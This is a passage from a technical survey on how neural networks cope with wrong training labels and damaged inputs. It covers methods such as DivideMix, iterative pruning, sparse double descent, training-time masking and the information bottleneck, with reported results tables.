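*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) trains two networks and discards suspect labels. At the start of each pass through the data, it sorts the images by how badly a network fits their labels. Images with a low loss keep their labels, although the method adjusts any that look doubtful. Images with a high loss lose theirs, and the two networks jointly guess new ones. Each network trains on the division made by the other, to avoid reinforcing its own mistakes. Sorting is harder under asymmetric noise, because the networks soon fit the wrong labels confidently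 and the losses no longer separate wrong labels from correct ones. *DivideMix* therefore penalises confident predictions at the start of training.

Xue and colleagues found that network size still matters with these methods. With ELR, the final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 training set at 40% symmetric noise, whereas without ELR it was absent even at 60% noise on a fifth of the data. Deleting weights further improved networks trained with ELR or DivideMix in some settings, including ELR on Stanford Cars at 71% noise. Xue and colleagues regard both methods as strong regularisation, which in their theory makes a network of the best intermediate size perform even better. Sparsity can thus add to the benefit of a method that targets wrong labels directly, but the comparison does not show that it could replace one.

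ELR and DivideMix also assume that networks learn correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that when every training step used the whole dataset, networks trained on arithmetic problems and on MNIST initially fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones. ELR and DivideMix use small batches, so this does not contradict their results, but it shows that the order of learning depends on how the network is trained.

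### Sparse networks on tables of data

In *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap* (2026), Schonfeld and Wisnia tested sparsity outside image classification, using tables of data such as sonar readings and measurements of glass. They define the feedback–truth gap as a network's accuracy on the noisy training labels minus its accuracy on clean validation labels. A large positive gap means that the network has fitted errors in the labels.

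One paper tested a sparse network that replaces the first hidden layer with a shortcut that copies the input forward, plus a branch with a small fixed set of connections. With 40% label noise, it was more accurate than the dense network on 93% of 30 datasets, compared with 57% when the labels were clean. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives a median of 3.28 percentage points in one place and about 8 in another.

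To separate the ingredients of this design, Schonfeld and Wisnia tested dense networks with the shortcut but no sparse branch, with strong weight decay, or with softened labels. The gap still appeared in more than 90% of the combinations of network and dataset at 40% noise. However, the paper also lists strong regularisation among the conditions under which the gap vanishes, which fits the link between density and weight decay. Replacing the designed wiring of the sparse branch with random wiring made no detectable difference. The paper's tables do not give the accuracy of the dense network with a shortcut, which is the most informative control, so the shortcut could still account for part of the gain.

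The sparse network was also compared with methods made for noisy labels, across the 30 datasets at 40% noise. One was forward correction, which adjusts the loss for the estimated pattern of mislabelling. Another was co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other to train on.

| Method | Median gap over training | Median validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0.121 | 64.6% |
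| Forward correction | 0.009 | 70.5% |
| Sparse network with shortcut | 0.000 | 77.0% |
| Co-teaching | 0.000 | 80.6% |

The sparse network recovered most of the accuracy that co-teaching did, with a small fraction of the dense network's computation. Its accuracy was highest when the sparse branch had intermediate strength. Schonfeld and Wisnia present the design as a way to study memorisation rather than as a practical remedy.

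### Evidence that larger is better, and tests at larger scale

Liu and Lu's main experiments instead favored wider networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units to add two numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible problems, with some answers replaced by random wrong ones. Once a network was large enough to fit every wrong answer, making it larger never reduced accuracy on unseen problems, and with the common ReLU units it usually improved accuracy. Stronger weight decay only raised the size at which this pattern began.

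When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the networks answered poorly but had still learned the rule. After Liu and Lu filtered each hidden unit's weights to keep only the strongest repeating wave pattern, the network was almost perfectly accurate. Modular addition has an exact rule that a network can represent as waves. A large network trained on photographs, which follow no such rule, may have more difficulty separating errors from what it has learned. Liu and Lu note an exception for networks that had to treat the two numbers alike and so could not fit all the wrong answers. For these, a well-chosen weight decay could work better than a larger size.

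*TPV* (2025) gives further evidence that width helps. In one experiment, pretrained MobileNetV2 networks of several widths learned to reproduce randomly noised copies of their own CIFAR-100 output scores. The wider networks' test predictions changed less, though slightly noisy scores are a much milder disturbance than wrong labels. In Xue and colleagues' simple model, noise variance can also fall at large widths when both weight decay and the number of examples per input are small.

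Damaged inputs can also produce a final ascent. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports one in autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input without labels. They were trained on noisy synthetic data and on single-cell measurements of gene activity. In the synthetic data, the ascent was clearest when every training example contained noise.

The largest recent test, reported in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), used language models of 472 million to 5.2 billion weights, trained on text with randomly inserted tokens (the word fragments that such models read). The inserted tokens came from a set of only five, the most disruptive choice the researchers had found. Larger models diverged more often, meaning that their training loss rose sharply. This was mostly due to depth. Widening a ten-layer model from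 542 million to 3.4 billion weights made little difference, but a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of the tokens were noise. The experiment measured whether training stayed stable, so it does not show that smaller models learned more from the clean text.

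## Does pruning help because the network is smaller?

Xue and colleagues deleted random weights before training, whereas engineers who want a compact network usually train the full one first and then choose which weights to delete. Experiments show that this second approach protects networks from wrong labels, mostly at high sparsity, and that having fewer weights explains only part of the benefit.

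### Training, deleting and training again

The standard method is iterative magnitude pruning, and Jin and colleagues used a version called learning-rate rewinding. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights, and it usually starts large and drops in stages.

1. Train the full network to the end.
2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Return the learning rate to its value from early in training, and train the surviving weights again from where they are.
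4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough.

Each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, so the network has about half its weights after three rounds and 8.6% after eleven. On CIFAR, Jin and colleagues trained the full network for 160 passes through the data, and each round added 150 more. By 91% sparsity, the network had gone through 1,810 passes, more than eleven times as many as the unpruned one. If the pruned network does better, the reason could be the missing weights or the extra training.

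To find out which, they ran 13 tests with wrong labels, using a small LeNet on MNIST, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They changed 5% to 60% of the training labels to a random other class, which is the symmetric noise of the running example. For each test they picked the sparsity that scored best on held-out images and compared that pruned network with the full one. The pruned network scored higher in 11 tests and tied in the other two.

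VGG-16 gained the most. The paper's text reports gains of 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points with 15%, 30% and 60% wrong labels, although one of the paper's tables implies about 37 points at 60%. The table below shows clean test accuracy for VGG-16 and some of the other networks, including two controls.

| Network and data | Wrong labels | Full network | Full network, long training | Narrower network | Pruned network |
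|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 93.4% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 15% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 68.5% | 71.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 37.3% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 59.7% | 60.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 60% | 39.0% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 44.2% |
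| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15% | 73.6% | 74.1% | 75.3% | 73.9% |

The running example, with 20% wrong labels, falls between the second and third rows. At that noise level, pruning would probably add 5 to 16 points for VGG-16. ResNet-20 would gain much less, since pruning added only 0.6 points at 15% noise and 2.4 at 30%. VGG-16 has about 15 million weights and ResNet-20 about 270,000, so the smaller network had memorised less for pruning to undo.

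### Longer training and narrower networks

In the long-training control, the full network followed the same schedule as the pruned one, including the learning-rate restarts, but kept all its weights. With clean labels, it matched or beat the pruned network on every dataset except MNIST, where another version of pruning did better. Extra training therefore accounts for nearly all of pruning's gains on clean data. With wrong labels, long training did worse than pruning in 9 of the 13 tests. For VGG-16, it was worse by 3.6 to 34.2 points.

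For the other control, Jin and colleagues shrank the network without pruning it. They trained a series of dense networks, each 80% as wide as the one before, for the usual number of passes. With clean labels, the narrower networks did worse than the pruned ones in four of five cases. With wrong labels, they came within 2.1 points of the pruned ones, and on MNIST they were ahead by up to 4 points. The ImageNet result is unclear because pruning is 0.36 points ahead in the paper's text, but the narrower network is 1.4 points ahead in its results table.

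Pruning helps with clean labels because of the extra training, and with wrong labels mostly because the network is smaller. The result with wrong labels is good evidence for the compression view, because narrowing a network involves neither retraining nor a careful choice of which weights to keep.

Which weights are deleted seems to matter less than how many. When Jin and colleagues deleted random weights in step 2, instead of those closest to zero, results were better in 9 of the 13 noisy tests. On CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, random deletion reached 46.4% and magnitude pruning 44.2%. VGG-16, however, did about 2 points worse with random deletion.

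Resetting the surviving weights to their early values in each round, and not just the learning rate, also helped against label noise. On MNIST with 15% wrong labels, it raised accuracy from 90.0% to 95.6%. This is probably because the surviving weights otherwise keep some of what the network memorised in earlier rounds.

### What the pruned network leaves out

Higher accuracy alone would not show that a pruned network had memorised less, but Jin and colleagues also measured the training loss separately on correct and wrong labels. At 30% noise, the full VGG-16 had an average loss of 0.12 on the wrong labels, in natural-logarithm units, which corresponds to giving a typical wrong label a probability of about 89%. After pruning, the loss was 2.99, or a probability of 5%. This is close to the 3.3% that a network would give each wrong label if it knew every true class, had memorised nothing and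 matched its confidence to the noise rate.

The pruned network also fitted the correct labels less well. The typical probability it gave them fell from 93% to 59%, compared with 70% for the ideal network. Part of this drop is a harmless loss of confidence, but part may come from real images that the network could no longer fit. The earlier evidence suggests that these would be rare examples.

After pruning, loss on the wrong labels rose in 11 of the 13 tests. It fell slightly on ImageNet, where the full ResNet-50 gave the wrong labels less probability than a uniform guess among the 1,000 classes. The full network had memorised hardly any of these labels, so pruning had little to prevent, and accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

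To test whether the gain depends on the final network being small, Jin and colleagues removed every training image whose given label the best pruned network failed to predict, then trained a full network on the rest. For VGG-16, this full network reached 91.2%, 89.9% and 82.2% at the three noise levels, 4 to 8 points better than the pruned network used as the filter. Filtering with the unpruned VGG-16 brought almost no gain because it had memorised the wrong labels and so rejected few of them.

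Limiting the network's size thus helped detect errors but hindered learning from the remaining images. Someone who wants accuracy and can run a large network would do better to use the pruned network only as a filter, then train the large one on the images that remain. However, filtering also removes any rare images that the pruned network got wrong, and this loss would not show up in average accuracy.

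### Moderate pruning can make overfitting worse

Jin and colleagues' main comparisons use the best sparsity for each network. *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) plots accuracy across the whole range of sparsity. He and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a fully connected network on MNIST, with 20%, 40% or 80% of the labels reshuffled. As they removed more weights, accuracy on clean test data fell, then rose well above that of the full network, then fell again. They divide this curve into four phases.

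| Phase | Fit to the noisy training labels | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Light | As good as the full network's | About the same as the full network's |
| Critical | Still good, but about to drop | Falls below the full network's, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | Clearly worse, because the network no longer fits many wrong labels | Well above the full network's |
| Collapsed | Drops sharply | Drops sharply |

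The Critical Phase lies around the interpolation threshold, where test error peaks in ordinary double descent. Once pruned past this threshold, the network can no longer fit every training label, and the wrong labels are the hardest to fit.

He and colleagues found a curve of the same shape whether they deleted weights by size, by their effect on the loss or at random, and with four retraining methods. It also appeared in VGG-16 and in a ResNet-101 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The dip was not visible without added label noise.

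More label noise moved the Critical Phase to lower sparsity, as it moves the ordinary double-descent peak to larger networks. More noise also moved the Sweet Phase to higher sparsity, because a network must lose more weights before it stops memorizing wrong labels. The best sparsity therefore depends on the share of wrong labels, which people training on real data rarely know.

The two papers agree when their results are compared at the same sparsity. Jin and colleagues chose the best point on each sparsity curve, which with noisy labels usually lies in the Sweet Phase, but they also measured lower sparsities. A pruned ResNet-20 that kept more than about 10% of its weights fitted the wrong labels slightly better than the full network did, and its loss on those labels rose only below that density. They attribute the better fit to extra training, whereas He and colleagues emphasise that test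 accuracy can fall at such sparsities. These accounts are compatible, because a network that trains longer and still has enough capacity to fit wrong labels will fit more of them.

Engineers commonly remove as many weights as they can without hurting performance, often 80% to 90%, while the Sweet Phase generally starts above 90%. If the training data has many wrong labels, a network with 70% of its weights removed may fit its training set as well as before and still classify new images worse than the original. A held-out set would reveal this, even one with noisy labels if the noise is symmetric. The engineer would need to test the network after every pruning round, because the Critical Phase can cover a narrow range of sparsities.

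He et al. found that when each training run was stopped at its best point, accuracy dipped only slightly in the Critical Phase and otherwise rose with sparsity until early in the Sweet Phase. The full network was less accurate than the sparse one even when stopped early, which suggests that pruning does more than slow memorisation. However, they chose the stopping points using test accuracy, which is not possible in practice, and the sparse networks had gone through many more rounds of training.

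He and colleagues also restored the deleted weights of a sparse ResNet-18, starting them at zero, and trained all the weights for another 160 passes at a low learning rate. The network soon overfitted severely, so its resistance to wrong labels had depended on the weights staying deleted.

*Sparse Double Descent* tests whether the distance between a network's initial and final weights explains the curve. On MNIST this distance peaked where accuracy was worst and shrank in the Sweet Phase, as expected if weights must move far to memorise errors. On CIFAR the distance had no such clear peak, so the explanation is incomplete.

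### Information in the choice of weights

If pruning works by limiting storage, the number of surviving weights should determine how much a network can memorise. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that the way the method selects those weights matters as well. They call the record of which weights stay and which go the mask, and treat it as a set of yes-or-no parameters. If training has shaped the mask, the mask itself holds information about the training data. They therefore define an effective parameter count which, apart from logarithmic factors, is

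p_eff = (number of weights kept) + I(mask; training data).

A mask drawn at random adds nothing to the count, while one that results from repeated training can add a lot. The most it can hold is the number of bits needed to write it down, which is the number of original weights times the entropy of the density. For a ResNet-18 pruned to 1% density this comes to

11 million × 0.081 ≈ 890,000 bits,

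or about eight bits for each of the 110,000 weights that remain. The 10,000 errors in the running example need only 68,000 bits, so in principle the mask alone has room for all of them. How much a real mask holds is unknown, because nobody can measure mutual information in networks of this size.

Kumar and colleagues support this definition with a theorem about predicting numbers from noisy targets. If a network fits n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, more closely than the noise should allow, its predictions must correlate with the noise in those targets. A lemma from information theory limits this correlation by the information the network contains about the data, which is at most about p_eff. A network with few effective parameters can therefore fit the data this closely only if its output changes sharply when the input changes a little. This steepness must grow at least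 in proportion to √(nd/p_eff).

The theorem offers a possible reason for the Critical Phase, though Kumar and colleagues don't discuss it. If a network still fits the wrong labels with a tenth of the effective parameters, its minimum steepness is about three times as high, and steep functions tend to be wrong near mislabelled images. But the theorem sets only a lower limit, and real networks may be much steeper.

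Kumar and colleagues compared networks of equal sparsity but with different masks. They used random data with random yes-or-no labels, noisy CIFAR-10, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with damaged images and correct labels. Networks from iterative magnitude pruning fitted more of the training set than networks pruned before training. This was also true on Fashion-MNIST, one of the few tests on damaged inputs. The experiments don't rule out that networks pruned before training are also harder to train, which could explain part of the gap.

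The argument fits Jin and colleagues' finding that random deletion usually beat magnitude pruning on noisy labels. A random mask contains no information about the label errors, though the remaining weights still contain some. The argument also means that sparsity is a poor measure of how much a network has stored, much as the number of weights is for full networks.

Kumar and colleagues limit their claims to models that go through the data many times and fit some of the noise. They suspect that a similar result holds for large language models, but their theorem does not apply to them because these models see most of their training text only once.

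### A sparse network that could not fit random labels

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) gave early evidence on masks chosen before training. The method passes one small batch of images through an untrained network and calculates how much weakening each connection would change the loss. It keeps the connections with the largest effect in either direction, deletes the others and trains the remaining network once, in the ordinary way.

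Lee and colleagues removed 99% of the 431,000 weights in a small convolutional network. The sparse network had a test error of 1.1% on MNIST, against 0.9% for the full network. When they repeated the random-label experiment on MNIST, the full network reached a very low training loss on the shuffled labels, even with weight decay, but the sparse one failed to fit them. In further runs, training loss on random labels rose as the networks became sparser.

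In this rare case, nominal capacity alone explains the failure. The sparse network had about 4,300 weights, or 138,000 bits at 32 bits each. Storing random labels for its 54,000 training images would take about 179,000 bits, so no training method could have made it memorise them all. A ResNet-18 at the same sparsity still has more than enough capacity to memorise the errors in the running example.

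The labels were either all true or all shuffled, so the experiment does not show that SNIP separates right labels from wrong ones in a mixed set. Lee and colleagues also used true labels every time they chose the mask. The surviving connections may therefore have suited the real classes, which would make random labels harder to fit for reasons other than the network's smaller size.

### Flat solutions work better than sparsity alone

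Researchers have more recently questioned whether sparsity is the right tool. *SAFE* presents a method for finding weights that are both sparse and flat. The method lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss at the weights themselves. It also gradually pulls the weights towards their nearest sparse version, and at the end it deletes the weights that are zero in that version, without retraining.

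The comparison method, ADMM, encourages sparsity in the same way but does not optimize for flatness. The table gives the full results for the ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels.

| Sparsity | 25% noise: sparse only | 25% noise: sparse and flat | 50% noise: sparse only | 50% noise: sparse and flat | 75% noise: sparse only | 75% noise: sparse and flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
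| 70% | 77.0% | 90.6% | 59.2% | 86.5% | 32.6% | 67.0% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 91.3% | 62.7% | 86.6% | 32.9% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 79.4% | 90.7% | 66.6% | 86.5% | 36.8% | 64.7% |
| 95% | 77.7% | 89.9% | 67.1% | 85.2% | 39.7% | 64.3% |

The sparsity level mattered much less than flatness, since the best level beat the worst by at most 8 points. The paper concludes that "sparsity alone is a poor remedy for label noise". The sparse-only results partly agree with He and colleagues' findings. At 25% noise, accuracy dips slightly at 80% sparsity and peaks at 90%, whereas at higher noise levels it is still rising at 95%. The dip is less than one point, about the size of the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence by itself. The flat networks have no dip, which is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' result that well-tuned regularisation removes double descent.

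The comparison probably makes sparsity look weaker than it is. Jin and colleagues' pruned ResNet-20 reached 74.6% accuracy with 60% wrong labels, while the best sparse-only network here reached 67.1% with 50% wrong labels, despite having twice as many channels. Jin and colleagues' method retrains after each deletion and can reach higher sparsities. The table also lacks a full network trained for flatness, so it can't show whether sparsity adds any benefit beyond flatness. At 75% noise, the flat networks became slightly less accurate as they got sparser, which suggests that sparsity adds little.

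He and colleagues argued that flatness does not explain the Sweet Phase, because their sparse networks moved to sharper solutions once the deleted weights returned. This does not contradict the results in *SAFE*, because pruning alone does not seem to make a network flat, but searching for flatness directly can still protect it from wrong labels. *SAFE* also prunes language models of 7 to 13 billion weights but does not corrupt their training text, so its findings on wrong labels concern only images.

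### Masks that last only during training

The network may not need to end up smaller if pruning helps by blocking errors during training. In *Label-Noise Resistant Learning via Optimal Brain Damage Masking* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues masked connections only in the classifier, the last layer, which turns an image's features into class scores. The gradient from a wrong label enters the network through this layer, so switching off some of its connections leaves fewer through which the error can spread.

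The method borrows its criterion from Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning technique that deletes the weights whose removal would raise the loss least. Under its assumptions, removing one classifier connection raises the loss by at most an eighth of the mean square of the signal it carries. Zhang and colleagues therefore score every connection by the typical size of its signal, scaled from 0 to 1. During training, connections that score at least 0.5 stay on, and each of the others stays on at a given step with a probability equal to its score. All connections are active when the network classifies new images.

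The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an eight-layer convolutional network with symmetric noise. JAL is a recent loss function designed for wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss with masking | JAL | JAL with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 75.2% | 78.4% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| 40% | 58.1% | 69.4% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| 60% | 38.8% | 59.6% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
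| 80% | 19.7% | 39.7% | 65.4% | 66.4% |

Masking doubled the accuracy of ordinary training at 80% noise. In the running example, it added about 3 percentage points, while switching to JAL added nearly 15. Masking added less than a point to JAL's accuracy at most noise levels, which was often within the variation between runs. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.1%.

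Compared with ordinary training, masked training produced much less confidence in wrong labels and about the same confidence in correct ones. Zhang and colleagues also prove that masking lowers an upper limit on how far wrong labels can distort the gradient. The proof holds for any mask, so it doesn't explain why theirs works better than a random one. The choice of connections seems to matter, because at 80% noise randomly dropping half of them reached 23.1% accuracy, while their mask reached 39.7%.

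On the real label errors in Clothing1M, masking gave modest gains, raising JAL from 70.3% to 71.7% and DivideMix from 74.8% to 75.5%. These gains come from limiting what the labels can change during training, not from a smaller model, since the final network is as large as the original.

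## Does a bottleneck on the representation keep wrong labels out?

Pruning and masking limit what training can store in the weights, whereas a bottleneck limits how much information about each image one layer passes to the next. In theory, this makes a network ignore clutter and damage in its training images. A bottleneck offers much less protection against wrong labels, because a representation that holds only a few bits about an image can use all of them to encode a memorised wrong label.

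### The objective and its variational form

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck around 2000. Let X be the image, Y its label and Z the representation, which the first part of the network, the encoder, computes from X. Training looks for the encoder that minimises

−I(Y; Z) + β I(X; Z).

The first term favors a representation that helps predict the label, and the second applies a penalty of β for every bit it keeps about the image. For CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the ideal representation holds only the class, which takes 3.32 bits.

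In 2017 Alemi and colleagues made the objective usable for large networks with the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which replaces both terms with bounds that training can calculate:

1. For each component of Z, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single number.
2. Training draws the component at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread.
3. The second part of the network, the decoder, predicts the label from the drawn values. Its cross-entropy replaces the first term, because lowering it raises a lower bound on I(Y; Z).
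4. A penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) per component, multiplied by β, replaces the second term.

The penalty measures how far each image's distribution lies from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for all images. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average penalty is never below I(X; Z). A component with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information about the image. Moving μ to 2 adds 2.9 bits, and shrinking σ to 0.1 adds 2.6 bits. The encoder therefore lowers the penalty by giving many images nearly the same blurred code.

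### Minimal representations ignore irrelevant detail

Achille and Soatto, whose penalty on the weights stopped a network from memorising random labels, also worked out what compressing the representation achieves. They define a nuisance as anything that affects the image but carries no information about the label, such as the lighting or a smudge on the lens. A representation is sufficient if it provides as much information about the label as the image does. It is minimal if it holds the fewest bits about the image among all sufficient representations. For a sufficient representation z and a nuisance n,

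I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

The nuisance is independent of the label, so z holds separate bits about each, and their total cannot exceed the bits z holds about the image. If z holds 20 bits about a CIFAR-10 photograph, 3.3 of them identify the class and at most 16.7 can describe the smudge and the lighting. If z holds only the 3.3 bits that identify the class, it cannot describe either. Achille and Soatto also show that some nuisance always accounts for the bits beyond that minimum, up to a remainder that is usually small. A sufficient representation is therefore least sensitive to nuisances exactly when it is minimal.

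A corollary applies this to layers. If a bottleneck lies between layers z₁ and z₂, and z₂ is still sufficient, then

I(z₂; n) ≤ I(z₁; z₂) − I(x; y).

The bottleneck can be a narrower layer or a noisy connection, such as one with dropout. Stacking layers has a similar effect, and the last layer is the least sensitive to nuisances, as long as training has kept it sufficient.

The argument for using bottlenecks against damaged inputs is that damage affecting images of every class alike is a nuisance, which a minimal representation drops. The argument fails if the damage hides the class. It also fails if the damage mostly affects one class, such as ships, because the damage then helps to predict the label.

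### Training on occluded and noisy images

In *Information Dropout* (2016), Achille and Soatto built datasets to test this idea. Cluttered MNIST surrounds one digit with 21 distractors, and with a small β the network passed on the distractors along with the digit. Occluded CIFAR pastes an MNIST digit over each CIFAR-10 photograph, and the task is to classify the photograph, with the digit as a nuisance.

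Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) used Occluded CIFAR to compare VIB with their own method, *Drop-Bottleneck*, which learns a separate probability of switching off each feature. They trained a network to classify the photographs, froze the encoder, and trained a new classifier to read the digit from the representation. As β rose, the digit classifier's error climbed to about 90%, the level of guessing, while the error on the photographs barely changed. Even larger values of β raised the error on the photographs as well. Compression removed the digit from the representation, as the theory predicts, but did not improve classification of the photographs.

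A bottleneck on the representation improved performance when Kim and colleagues trained agents to explore three-dimensional mazes. Rewards in these mazes are rare, so the agent also earns a bonus for reaching views that look new. A screen in the lower right quarter of the view showed random pictures or noise, which can let the agent keep earning the bonus without exploring. Kim and colleagues calculated the bonus from compressed features of the view. The table gives the average total reward per episode in randomly generated mazes where the goal is hardest to find.

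| What the screen shows | No bottleneck | VIB | Drop-Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal pictures that change with one of the agent's actions | 14.9 | 23.5 | 28.8 |
| Noise that changes at every step | 11.7 | 25.4 | 29.1 |
| Noise that changes with one of the agent's actions | 10.3 | 22.3 | 26.9 |
| No screen | 33.0 | – | 42.7 |

Drop-Bottleneck raised the reward by 93% to 161% with a screen and by 29% without one. The gain came only from the bonus, because the part of the agent that chooses actions still received the full noisy view.

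Both experiments included the clutter at test time as well as in training. They show that a bottleneck can discard irrelevant input, but they do not measure whether it helps a network trained on damaged images classify clean ones.

### Wrong labels with unlimited data

A wrong label enters the objective through the first term, which determines what the representation should keep. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the bottleneck vulnerable, because rewarding information about the given labels also rewards information about the wrong ones.

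With unlimited data, however, errors that depend only on the true class leave the ideal representation unchanged. In the running example, only a photograph's true class helps to predict its given label, so the minimal sufficient representation is still the class, which takes 3.32 bits. This holds as long as the image determines the class and no two classes have the same mix of given labels. For ten classes with symmetric noise, the mixes become identical only when 90% of the labels are wrong.

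Baygorrea and Gomes state a matching result for a network's predictions. If errors depend only on the true class, and the weights do not depend on which errors occurred, the predictions carry no information about individual errors. They also tested MNIST with every training label wrong. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below guessing, but the predictions still carried information about the true class, because a label that is never correct rules out one class.

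Label noise narrows the range of useful values of β. In the running example, the class provides about 1.96 bits about the given label instead of 3.32, but the penalty for storing it is still 3.32β. Keeping the whole class is therefore better than keeping nothing only if β is below about 0.59, compared with 1 for correct labels.

### An encoder that stores every label

The penalty stops helping when the training set is finite, as real ones are. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) describes an encoder that outputs each training image's given label. This representation takes 1 bit with two equally common classes and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits with ten, the same as a representation of the true class. The variational penalty is likewise the same for a cat labelled "ship" as for a real ship if the encoder gives both the same code.

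The two encoders score differently on the first term. On the training set of the running example, the true class provides 1.96 bits about the given label, while the stored label provides all 3.32. The objective is therefore

- −1.96 + 3.32β for the encoder that has learned the true classes, and
- −3.32 + 3.32β for the encoder that has stored the given labels.

The representation needs 3.32 bits per image whether the encoder memorises the labels or follows the rule, so the memorising encoder is better by 1.36 bits per image at every β. When β exceeds 1, an encoder that keeps nothing is better than both. So if the encoder can be any function, no penalty on the representation makes the rule the best choice. A penalty on information in the weights does favour the rule, because the weights store it only once.

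A real encoder's architecture and training can make such a lookup table hard to learn. But that protection comes from limits on the encoder, which the bottleneck penalty does not measure.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a guarantee for encoders fixed before anyone sees the training data. The number of examples needed then falls exponentially as bits are removed from the representation, but in the worst case, reaching 1% error can take 2¹⁰⁰ examples even with a 2-bit representation. The guarantee no longer holds if the encoder learns from the labelled data. The researchers suggest learning the compressed features without labels, which would also keep wrong labels out of the encoder.

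The memorising encoder shows that a fully compressed representation can contain every wrong label, so compression during training would not be evidence of resistance to label noise. A well-known dispute over whether ordinary training compresses representations therefore matters less here. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that it does, even without a compression penalty. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that networks with the common ReLU units show no such compression, and suggested that the earlier result came from saturating units and the method used to estimate mutual information.

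### Counting what the encoder has learned

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the theory by adding a second term. With n training examples, they prove that the gap between training loss and loss on new data is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

√((I(X; Z | Y) + I(φ; S)) / n).

I(X; Z | Y) is the information that the representation keeps about the image beyond its label, and I(φ; S) is the information that the encoder φ contains about the training set S. The counterexample shows why the second term is needed. On the training images, the memorising encoder keeps nothing beyond the given label, so the first term does not detect the memorisation. But anyone who has the images and this encoder can recover all the given labels, so in the running example I(φ; S) is at least 68,000 bits,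 or 1.36 bits per image. This makes the bound too large to guarantee anything.

The second term is zero for a frozen encoder trained on other data, since that encoder cannot contain errors from this training set. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as "not the only or necessary way" to control the gap.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) linked the new term to description length. The information that an encoder contains about the training set is at most the encoder's entropy, which is at most the entropy of the weights, which is at most the average length of a code for them. A network whose weights have a short description therefore has a small encoder term, and that description is the first part of the two-part code. The bound is very loose if the code lists every weight.

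For a tighter measure, Yang and colleagues imagine sending the training labels in blocks. After each block, sender and recipient train the same network on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The regret is the total number of bits sent minus the final network's cross-entropy on the training labels. In the running example, the random errors alone mean that sending the labels takes at least 68,000 bits on average. A network that ends up fitting every label has a final cross-entropy close to zero, so its regret includes all 68,000 bits. A network that doesn't fit the errors has a final cross-entropy of about 68,000 bits, so its regret includes only the extra bits sent while it was learning the classes.

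Yang and colleagues prove that the description length of the weights, measured against the weights that the same training procedure tends to produce, is at most the average regret. The proof needs a condition that fails under strong memorisation, when the weights almost determine the training labels, so it probably does not cover a network that has memorised 10,000 wrong labels.

They also used 540 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 to test how well different measures predict the gap between training and test performance. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

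| Measure | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Information kept beyond the label | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| The same plus the encoder term | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Adding the encoder term improved the predictions, which supports the correction by Kawaguchi and colleagues. But the networks differed in depth, batch size, weight decay and dropout, not in the share of wrong labels, so the comparison does not show how well any of the measures detects memorised errors.

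### Bottlenecks trained on wrong labels

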